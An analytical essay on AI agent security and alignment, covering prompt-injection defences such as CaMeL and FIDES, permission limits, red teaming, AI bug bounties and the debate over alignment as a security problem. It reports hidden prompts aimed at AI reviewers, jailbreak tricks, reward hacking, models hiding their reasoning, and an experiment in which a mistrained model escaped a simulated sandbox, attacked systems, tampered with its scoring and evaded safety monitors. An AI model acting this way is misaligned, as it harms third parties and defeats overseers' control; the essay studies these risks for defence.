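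CaMeL, a 2025 design, has the privileged model write a short computer program for the whole task before the system fetches any data. If a user asks to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes, the program fetches the notes, passes them to the quarantined model to summarize, and sends the colleague the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

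Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it individually. They found that protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee the security of the group. Their extension of CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data separate when agents communicate, reduced the success rate to 0.0%.

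Microsoft researchers built a similar system called FIDES and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Using GPT-4o, and after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies switched on. But without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES only 52.5%.

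Better models should reduce this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their extension shrank as models became more capable, and was modest with the strongest. Some tasks may involve no loss. Kolluri and colleagues tested a later design based on FIDES on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, where attackers diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted the protected agent, which completed at least as many tasks as the undefended one. However, those tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do either without acting on anything a stranger had written.

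CaMeL also uses more tokens and slows the agent down. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays roughly 10 to 100 times as long as with no defence. Both papers propose rival defences, so their researchers had some reason to emphasise CaMeL's overhead. But a pharmacy would notice even a much smaller delay.

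Much of the loss in banking was deliberate, because many of the tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy blocks payments that result from such instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more generally that useful agents sometimes have to follow instructions they find in data, such as a web page that explains how to use an unfamiliar service. It concludes that separation would stop many prompt injections but is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

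The refund agent constantly has this difficulty, because whether it should pay depends on what the customer wrote. Costa and colleagues describe a compromise but did not test it. The quarantined model could read the email and answer only yes or no to a fixed question, such as whether the customer reports a missing parcel. The privileged model would see only that answer and take the amount and the card from the pharmacy's own records. At worst, a malicious email could then obtain an unjustified refund of a real order to the card that paid for it. A customer could get the same result by lying, so the pharmacy would still face ordinary refund fraud, as it presumably did before it bought the agent.

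### Why a limit works whatever the cause

CaMeL and FIDES protect against attackers who plant text in outside data, but both assume that the planning model itself is trustworthy. If that model misreads the refund policy or pursues the wrong aim, it can produce a harmful plan from trusted instructions. The $2,000 cap doesn't depend on that assumption, because the payment system adds up the day's refunds and stops them at the limit, whether the agent was following a hidden instruction, had misplaced a decimal point or was trying to raise its score for closed cases.

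Permission limits are the strongest overlap between security and AI safety because they constrain hijacking, honest mistakes and misaligned action. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions, by contrast, does little about honest mistakes, and a clearer refund policy does little about hijacking. Permission limits also work before anyone has diagnosed the problem. On the first day of an incident, the pharmacy may not know why the agent has been paying strangers, but it knows the most it can have lost in refunds.

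The spending limit has to cover every way the agent can pay, and it has to stay in place when people are busy and want to raise it. Rescorla points out that the same capabilities make an agent both useful and dangerous, so there will always be pressure to loosen the limits.

He also notes that restricting what a compromised model can do won't help when the harm lies in its answer. In 2025, a researcher found hidden prompts in 18 papers on a preprint site, some of which told AI reviewers to give a positive review. Access control can't separate a manipulated favourable review from an honest one, because both require the same permission to express an opinion.

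### Permitted and still harmful

Suppose the refund agent handles 20,000 requests a day, most of them routine questions about orders and deliveries, under the daily cap of $2,000. If someone hijacks it, the pharmacy can lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds, though leaks of medical details need their own limits. Even if nobody attacks and the agent mishandles only one request in a thousand, it will wrong 20 customers a day, or about 7,300 a year, through actions it had permission to take.

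Halving the cap would halve the worst loss from a hijacking, but it would not help the 20 customers. It might even increase their number, because more valid refunds would have to wait. Many of the errors don't count towards the cap. A refused refund costs the pharmacy nothing, so an agent that refused every claim would stay within its limits. Telling an asthma patient to send back her only inhaler requires the same permission as answering a question about opening hours, so removing that permission would block both replies.

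Costa and colleagues found a milder example when testing FIDES. One task was to change a user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planning model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which were untrusted. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking the payment's description. The decision was poor, but it complied with the policy because no untrusted text had influenced it. Kolluri and colleagues say that controls of this kind can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but accept that they can't guarantee safety when the model misunderstands something or makes something up.

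The pharmacy could have staff check more of the agent's work. Reviewing all 20,000 daily requests at two minutes each would take about 667 hours, or 83 people on eight-hour shifts, which would leave little point in having the agent. If staff checked a random 1% instead, they would read 200 cases a day and come across an error about once every five days.

Access control becomes more useful once somebody has worked out which errors matter. The pharmacy could remove the agent's power to refuse refunds, so that the agent must either pay a claim or pass it to a person. A security engineer could build this fairly easily, but would first need someone from customer service to explain that people often give up when their claims are refused. Medical advice is harder to control this way. The pharmacy could forbid the agent to discuss medicines, but the agent would then be much less useful. If the pharmacy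 allows such replies, access control can't block only the dangerous ones, because they need the same permission as the safe ones.

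## Can unsafe behaviour be found and fixed like a software vulnerability?

Since access control can't block only the dangerous replies, the pharmacy has to find those replies and get the model to stop giving them. Security teams do something similar with software flaws, which they call vulnerability management. A CISO would naturally want to extend it to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

### How a software flaw gets fixed

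*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in a video-processing application found by Microsoft's AI red team, which tests AI products by trying to make them fail. The application used an out-of-date copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially written file to make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

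A flaw in widely used software typically goes through seven steps. Someone discovers it, then reports it privately to the software's maintainers so they can act before attackers hear of it. It gets an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of known flaws, so users can check whether their version is affected. An analyst gives it a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage that would do. Programmers write a patch, testers verify it by repeating the attack, and the maintainers publish the details.

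The pharmacy's website chatbot runs on another company's model. A father tells it that his two-year-old has a fever and that the only medicine in the house is his own painkiller. The chatbot usually tells him not to give the child the painkiller, but occasionally it replies with the adult dose. This is a dangerous malfunction, and each of the seven steps is hard to apply to it.

### Who would discover the wrong dose?

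In *Why Security Teams Should Own AI Red-Teaming*, Givre argues that security staff should do the testing. The people who built an AI system have focused on making it perform well, and companies don't usually rely on developers to check their own code for security holes. Security staff are used to looking for ways to break things, which he considers the hardest part to teach. They would still have to learn how a program assembles instructions, messages and retrieved documents into the model's input, what the model's tools can do, and how to evaluate answers that vary from one run to the next. He says none of this requires a background in machine learning. Givre's company sells this training to security staff, but his point about developers is a good one and applies equally to the department that wanted the system.

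Microsoft's experience supports him on machine learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks, and sometimes better. For example, one model usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when the testers wrote them across an image.

However, Givre defines the job as finding out "what an attacker can make the system do that the developer didn't intend", and the father isn't an attacker. A tester using this definition would try to extract other customers' records from the chatbot, and might succeed, but would have no particular reason to pose as a worried parent.

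Microsoft's red team started with a scope close to Givre's definition and then widened it. The team, which Microsoft set up in 2018, at first looked mainly for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning model. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and it increasingly looked for harmful content as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm a product could do and working backwards, much as a hazard analyst would. Testers may imitate a scammer or an ordinary user, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident. In one operation, the testers posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as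 a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender, ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

Testers also have to recognise a bad answer. Microsoft's team can use a second language model to detect hate speech, but found this less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it relied on experts. A security tester at the pharmacy might read the adult dose and miss the mistake. A pharmacist would notice it, and would probably also ask better questions, such as ones about children's medicines that come in two strengths. Expertise is likely to matter in child safety too. Anyone can spot an openly sexual message to a child, but a child-protection worker is more likely to recognise the flattery and requests for secrecy that may come before it.

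Security staff and specialists can share the work. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives outside testers a set of harmful questions about biology and pays them for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer all of them. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy, so a tester who is good at defeating safeguards doesn't need to know enough biology to judge them. The pharmacy could similarly have pharmacists write the questions and grade the answers, while security staff look for wordings that make the chatbot fail.

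The choice of testers affects what testing finds, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues showed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They examined six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Hired crowdworkers and conference visitors had only 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts had more time, and testing lasted six or seven months in two cases. Every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

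All six exercises took place before 2024, and the companies disclosed only part of what they did, so the exercises don't show how companies decide on releases now. But the explanation that Feffer and colleagues suggest is still plausible. An internal team may have conflicting interests that stop it from recommending that the company block a release, while an outside team may recommend blocking the release but usually can't enforce that. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies. Such a team is a control owner. It can establish that the chatbot gives adult doses for toddlers, but someone else decides whether to keep the chatbot online.

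Leal (2025), in *Security methods, safety goals*, calls adversarial testing "a security method in service of safety outcomes". He thinks whoever is responsible for it needs both security expertise and a mandate to care about harm to people. This is more convincing than the argument for giving the job to security staff because of their mindset alone, although the example of the wrong dose suggests that they would also need a pharmacist's help.

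### Where would an outsider report it?

Suppose the father realises the answer is wrong and wants to warn somebody. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The sample left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the pharmacy, which are probably even less prepared.

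Policies that mention AI mostly accept the kinds of flaw a security team would recognise. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of 11 mentions, harmful or insecure output in ten of 22, and hallucination, where a model makes something up, in one of seven. Companies that excluded AI flaws gave reasons such as a lack of demonstrable impact, behaviour expected from a model, and results that nobody could reproduce consistently. Amazon explained that some of these problems may concern responsible use of AI and have no clear security impact for it to verify.

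The largest developers have since built separate routes for some of these reports. Many run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The programme that Google announced in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google says it cares about these issues but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle problems with content, and that it asks people to use the feedback function in its products instead.

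OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers agents that an outsider can reliably hijack, and other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. As worded, the second category would include a misaligned action with no attacker involved. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, but in a separate private programme OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats all of its biological safety tests.

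Anthropic also has two programmes. One is a security bounty for infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for them. The other is the biology programme described above, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The table adds Microsoft's rules for its Copilot assistant, from the *Copilot Bounty Program*, and shows what would happen if each company's chatbot gave the father the wrong dose.

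| Programme | What it mainly pays for | What happens to a report of the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI bounty | Security and abuse issues in AI products | Goes to the product's feedback function |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, other material harm by agents, leaks of proprietary information | Possible reward, case by case, if there is a direct path to harm and a discrete fix |
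| Anthropic, security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Goes to a separate email address |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Out of scope |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Flaws with a demonstrable security impact | Goes to the security portal as "AI derived harm", normally with no reward |

The exclusions are understandable, because chatbot mistakes are easy to find and a company that paid for every one would soon have more reports than it could read. But the rewards steer researchers towards hijacked agents and biological weapons, and away from ordinary malfunctions. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving AI companies and found that most incidents concerned content safety, while companies and academics concentrated on technical flaws.

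Some of the reports don't clearly belong to either team. OpenAI says its safety and security bounty teams may pass reports to each other depending on "scope and ownership". A smaller company with a single security inbox might close the father's report as out of scope.

### What would its number and severity score be?

A CVE entry identifies which versions of which product have a flaw. It is hard even to define the flaw that led the chatbot to give the wrong dose. The chatbot might make the same mistake with a different painkiller or a three-year-old, or only when the father mentions that he has no other medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers have little insight into why, or into which other prompts would do the same. The father may therefore have found an isolated error or one of many with the same cause.

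A provider can also change the model beneath a product without changing the product's version number, according to Brian Blakley, CISO of Bellini Capital, in Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance*. A product that uses a model to rank software flaws might rate an unchanged flaw urgent today and minor tomorrow. The wrong dose could likewise disappear after an update that nobody intended as a fix, and return after the next one.

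The CVSS severity score measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. The wrong dose could kill a child, but on a strict reading its base score is zero, because it reveals no secrets, alters no records and leaves the website running.

Microsoft has published severity ratings for AI systems, but they also depend on the security impact. A prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data without the user doing anything is "critical", and one that needs the user to click something is "important". An injection that only changes what the model writes is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI. So if a stranger hid text on a web page that caused the chatbot to recommend adult doses for toddlers, the attack would get no security rating. Separate assessment may well be the right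 choice, but the pharmacy then needs a way to compare the two kinds of result. Otherwise it could easily deal with a moderate data leak before a lethal answer, because only the leak has a severity rating.

### What could anyone patch?

The developers of the video application could replace FFmpeg because they knew which component was at fault. The chatbot's developers have no faulty component to replace, because the weights that produced the wrong dose also produce the chatbot's good answers.

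The model's developer could train it further on examples of parents asking about medicines. This might work, but it can cause a regression, where a repair breaks something that worked before. The model might become so cautious about children that it refuses to give the correct dose of a children's medicine. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures led models to refuse harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a remedy can introduce new risks. Microsoft therefore alternated between red teaming and repair over several rounds for its Phi-3 models, instead of testing once at the end.

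The pharmacy can't retrain a closed model, so it has to work around the problem. It could add a warning to the chatbot's instructions, filter its answers, or send every question about a child's medicine to a pharmacist. The last option is the most reliable if the pharmacy can recognise such questions, but it gives the pharmacist more work. Security teams do something similar when a patch isn't ready. Blakley argues that AI has made it faster to find flaws but not to fix them, so companies should focus on reducing their exposure in the meantime. A CISO's experience would be useful here. The pharmacy could stop the chatbot from answering questions about children's doses within the hour, long before anyone understood the cause.

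Repairs also need checking after every change to the model. Blakley's team keeps a set of test scenarios and compares the product's answers with earlier, validated ones. The team also stays on a fixed version of a model where the provider allows it. Blakley can't point to an incident at his company caused by a silent update, but admits that this "may only mean we weren't measuring the right thing".

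The bounty programmes are limited partly because unsafe behaviour is hard to fix. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as excluding some problems that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google as saying that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI's newer safety programme will consider flaws outside its listed categories if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many unsafe behaviours have no such steps, even when they do serious harm.

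### What do 3,000 clean tests prove?

A tester verifies a software patch by repeating the attack to see whether it still works. But if the chatbot gives the father a good answer after a repair, this proves very little, because it usually gave him a good answer before the repair.

Testers can run the chatbot many times instead. Suppose it fails at a rate *p*, each test is independent, and the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask. The probability of no failures in 3,000 tests is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of failure-free tests gives roughly the same limit.

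If people use the system ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be much lower, or even zero, but the tests haven't shown that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million clean results. At a minute per answer, a pharmacist would need 500,000 hours to check them, or more than 250 years of full-time work. Microsoft's red team uses software to repeat tests at scale and estimate how often a failure occurs, but in medicine someone still has to judge the answers reliably.

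Random tests can also miss a rare situation in which the chatbot always fails. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is in the father's position and every one of them gets the adult dose. A test of 3,000 random questions has a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of including no such customer, so the chatbot would probably pass. If it answered 20,000 questions a day, it would give about two parents a day a dangerous answer. A pharmacist who thought to ask the father's question would find the problem on the first try.

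These calculations concern average-case assurance, or how often a system fails in ordinary use. Worst-case assurance concerns whether someone who tries hard can make it fail. Suppose a user wants instructions for a biological weapon and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is about 50% after 700 attempts and about 99% after 5,000 (1 − 0.999^5000). A program can make the attempts automatically, and the attacker may need only one to work.

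Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, while one who keeps sending the same failed prompt may do worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They conclude that the practical goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth, as in the rest of computer security. One way is to limit attempts. If the company closed an attacker's account after 100 tries, his chance of success would fall from 99% to about 10%, even though the model hadn't changed. The company would also have to make it difficult for him to open new accounts.

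A good result on one kind of assurance is weak evidence about the other. A chatbot might answer ordinary dosage questions almost perfectly but fail against a determined attacker, or it might resist every attack but regularly mislead parents. Security staff are used to treating a single working attack as a defect that somebody must fix. That standard is sensible for weapons instructions, but it would keep the pharmacy's chatbot offline for ever, because some wording will always produce a poor answer. People who measure product quality are used to tolerating a small percentage of errors, which would be reckless with weapons instructions. Any organisation that tests for both kinds of assurance needs a separate standard for each.

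OpenAI's safety bounty programme accepts reports of agents being hijacked through planted text only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Givre says that an attack which works in four attempts out of ten "is still a finding". If each email had an independent 40% chance of working, an attacker who sent three would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, yet the attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold. The threshold is a poor measure of danger, though it does make reports easier for OpenAI's staff to confirm, which is presumably its purpose.

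### Who else needs to know?

Once a software flaw has been patched, publishing its details helps people who haven't installed the patch yet, but publishing a jailbreak that still works mainly helps attackers. Anthropic's two programmes differ accordingly. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing with it. Its model safety programme requires a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

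Secrecy is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons, but it is harmful if other companies' models have the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention several jailbreaks that work on many different models. Leal reports a test of 24 leading models set up as company chatbots with identical safeguards. Attackers could exploit all of them, with success rates from a few per cent to well over 60%. Anthropic says in its security policy that it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its model safety programme has no such exception, so a researcher who found that a jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor.

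Software has a comparable problem when many products include the same faulty component, but a CVE number helps the products' owners find out about it. Someone who finds a flaw shared by several models may have to contact each company separately, and the companies may not respond. Piao and colleagues report that researchers told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language systems, and most of the companies did not introduce a fix at the time.

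Deployers and developers also have to pass reports to each other. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, even if they found them through Copilot. The father can't tell whether the wrong answer he got came from the pharmacy's instructions, its filter or the model, so he doesn't know whom to contact. If the pharmacy investigates and concludes that the model is at fault, it has to convince the provider, whose other customers may include a hospital with the same problem.

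Piao and colleagues note that other researchers have called for standard report forms, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and relays that pass a report along the supply chain. Some of these researchers want disclosure to cover bias, invalid results and misuse as well as security flaws. Legal protection is the furthest along, with 67% of the policies that mention AI offering some form of it, compared with 18% of the others. A relay would help the hospital only if someone there tested its chatbot after receiving the warning, because the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another, depending on its instructions and filters.

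## Is alignment a security problem?

Random tests are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will find. Some AI researchers think they are also a poor guide to what training will find, because training is itself a search that will find any flaws the developers leave in it. They argue that alignment therefore needs the habits of a security engineer. Others think the comparison is misleading. If the first group is right, security staff may be able to help make models behave well, as well as contain them when they don't.

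### Asking how a thing can be made to fail

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with the address where the company should post them. The friend was surprised that ants came by post. Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He says good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals can't help thinking about "how things can be made to fail".

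Like Givre, he thinks this habit is harder to teach than the technical subjects. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply to his essay, objects that the habit isn't unique to security and that universities have taught it successfully for centuries. If so, a machine-learning researcher may well have the habit, while a CISO who rose through compliance may lack it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file that contains users' passwords. A programmer with the security mindset doesn't want to rely on the file staying hidden, so she stores only a one-way hash of each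 password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't reverse. A thief who reads the file can't log in with what he finds.

### From attackers to training

Yudkowsky starts with an ordinary program that accepts one-kilobyte inputs. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and he supposes that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. Yudkowsky thinks the attacker's search matters more than his hostility, because anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states it would never reach by chance.

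Training an AI also selects for an outcome, which is a high score. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* points out that anyone who expects an AI to maximise its score by doing what they want is implicitly claiming that nothing else would score higher. One researcher suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would be motivated to do science and make art. But it could score far better by surrounding itself with encrypted strings of zeros and then revealing the key, since the apparently random data would suddenly compress to almost nothing. The AI wouldn't be malfunctioning, because it would be maximising the reward it was given.

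The refund agent's false promises could arise in the same way, if its developer scored it by the number of cases it closed. Suppose it starts by making a false promise in one case in 10,000, which 3,000 random tests would probably miss. The promise closes the case every time, so training makes it more common. If each round of training doubled the odds of a false promise relative to honest work, the agent would make false promises in most cases after 14 rounds. Real training is messier, but a behaviour can be too rare for testers to notice and still common enough for training to reinforce.

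Yudkowsky concludes that developers shouldn't rely on a dangerous outcome being unlikely. He describes arguing with someone who thought an AI was unlikely to improve itself rapidly overnight, while nobody was watching. Yudkowsky replied that the system should measure its own improvement and, if it passed a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approved, so that safety didn't depend on guessing how fast it would improve. More generally, he says, an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded.

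### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, answered Yudkowsky in 2023. He thinks computer security is a poor model for alignment because most fields don't resemble it and machine learning has quirks that intuitions from other fields don't fit. More importantly, he argues, the training process is not an adversary. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and soon get past it nearly every time. An alignment method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time faces no such opponent in training, so Pope considers it very close to a solution.

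He accepts that users attack models after release, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. But he doesn't think the possibility of a hostile AI makes today's training adversarial. He thinks the aim should be to avoid creating one, and that the way children acquire values is a better guide to doing so than computer security. A parent who treated a child as a hostile system to be locked down would probably do a bad job.

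Some of his critics agree that the laws of training are neutral. But they reply that training produces a model that may reason about the people overseeing it, and that whether it becomes hostile depends on the data and scoring rules its developers choose. In their view, developers therefore have to ask, before an adversary exists, how those choices could go wrong, because afterwards may be too late. This concern has become less hypothetical since 2023. OpenAI reports that training versions of several frontier models explicitly reason, without being prompted, about what their grader will reward.

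Another reply doesn't require a hostile AI. Suppose a developer trains a model to write software and deducts points for every security flaw the graders find, but not for flaws too subtle for them to notice. If code with subtle flaws is easier to write or performs better on the tests, training will favour it. The developer will then have trained the model to write code that deceives the graders, even though nobody wanted to deceive them. The developer wrongly assumed that code had no flaws if the graders found none, and training can favour code for which that assumption is false.

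Pope seems right that training doesn't adapt to a defence the way an attacker does, but it doesn't sample at random either. If 99% of the training tasks reward honest work and 1% reward cheating, the model can learn to recognise the 1% and cheat on those tasks. How much this matters depends on whether the model also cheats on other tasks.

### Imagined failures and demonstrated ones

Another complaint is that security culture gives too much credit for imagining disasters. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's 2017 sequel, draws on consulting experience to describe how large companies prevent fraud. These companies know roughly what fraud costs them each year, and it is a tiny part of their expenses, so they decline the more elaborate precautions their security experts want. If the experts were right, the commenter suggests, the financial system should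 be about to collapse. A reader of Schneier's essay similarly remarks that listening to the ordinary engineer is often better, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones.

Pope adds that people in computer security can check imagined failures against real outcomes, such as whether an attacker got into the database. Alignment mostly lacks such a check. If one person proposes a training method and another describes how a superintelligence would subvert it, neither can test whether it would.

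Security people have an answer to this. Arbital quotes Schneier's demand to anyone who vouches for a system's security, "Show me what you've broken." It recommends asking would-be AI safety experts for the same kind of record. Some failures that sound fanciful have also happened. Companies used to send automatic mail from an invented address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

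Yudkowsky's side would have to show that training finds loopholes without an attacker's help, and that the resulting model does serious harm in other settings. Pope's side would have to show that developers can keep most of their training free of such loopholes, and that the few they miss have small effects, so that a model that sometimes cheats on a coding test doesn't go on to attack other people's computers.

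### Eighty flawed environments

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tests part of this. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as a test of whether training flaws had contributed to that summer's incidents, in which AI models attacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models learn partly in reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with tools and a scoring rule. A coding environment, for instance, might give the model a broken program and score the repair by how many tests the program then passes. If the model can edit the tests, it can get full marks without repairing anything.

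Anthropic deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments with loopholes. The company's monitoring had caught a model cheating in some of them during real training runs, and reviewers had found the loopholes in the others. Anthropic then ran the newly trained model through simulations, some based on the summer's incidents. Another language model simulated the computers and networks, so the attacks could do no damage.

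The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring, to give advice on making bioweapons when a grader would reward it, and to keep trying to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

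In a later assessment, Anthropic reported results from one simplified simulation, modelled on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The task was impossible to complete honestly, and the instructions stated that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. The deliberately mistrained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%), while eight ordinary Anthropic models never did. The break-in was easy by design, so the test measured willingness to attack more than skill.

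This is good evidence that cheating learned in training can spread to much more serious behaviour with no attacker involved. It also fits Anthropic's earlier finding, from 2025, that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom recount that finding in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

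Comparing the mistrained model with its earlier version is more informative than comparing it with public models, which differ from it in many ways. But the earlier version had also had less training of every kind. A closer comparison would be with a model given equal training on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

The experiment also used a higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training does. Anthropic admits that some slip into its normal training, so the eight ordinary models were presumably trained on a few, yet they never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. This gives some support to Pope's view that small mistakes have small effects. But one of the eight, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a different simulation. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape a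 sandbox, but it hasn't confirmed this and doesn't think reward hacking is the only cause of the incidents. It credits its own work on training quality for the ordinary models' better results. That explanation is plausible but flattering to Anthropic, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that work from other differences between the models.

Pope could say, with some justification, that he would expect this result. On his view, Anthropic rewarded a model for cheating and got a model that cheats, and the remedy is to stop rewarding it. Yudkowsky's side could reply that the loopholes were real and that competent people had created them by accident. The remaining disagreement is about how hard such loopholes are to avoid, and Anthropic's experience in the spring is relevant to that question.

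### What Anthropic found when it stopped to look

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. By the spring, staff were producing new training environments faster than they could check them. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, in some training runs. Developers try hard to avoid this because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is really doing.

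In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a specification for every environment and reward, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. The review flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. Anthropic had been building tools to monitor for such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, several generations earlier, which suggests that keeping training clean is hard. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

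A security engineer would recognise nearly all of this as a change freeze, a configuration standard and a review before release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests, while labelling this as speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure that all of them kept the chain of thought out of the scoring. It estimates that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the fault, which affected 8% of environments. If 8% of the samples were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 without a faulty one would be about one in 4,000, although the person checking would have to know what to look for.

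### Which of these jobs suit a security engineer?

Tighter sandboxes and network rules would not have changed what the mistrained model tended to do, because that tendency came from the scoring rules. Those controls might still have contained the model, so treating a model as a possible insider is a sensible precaution.

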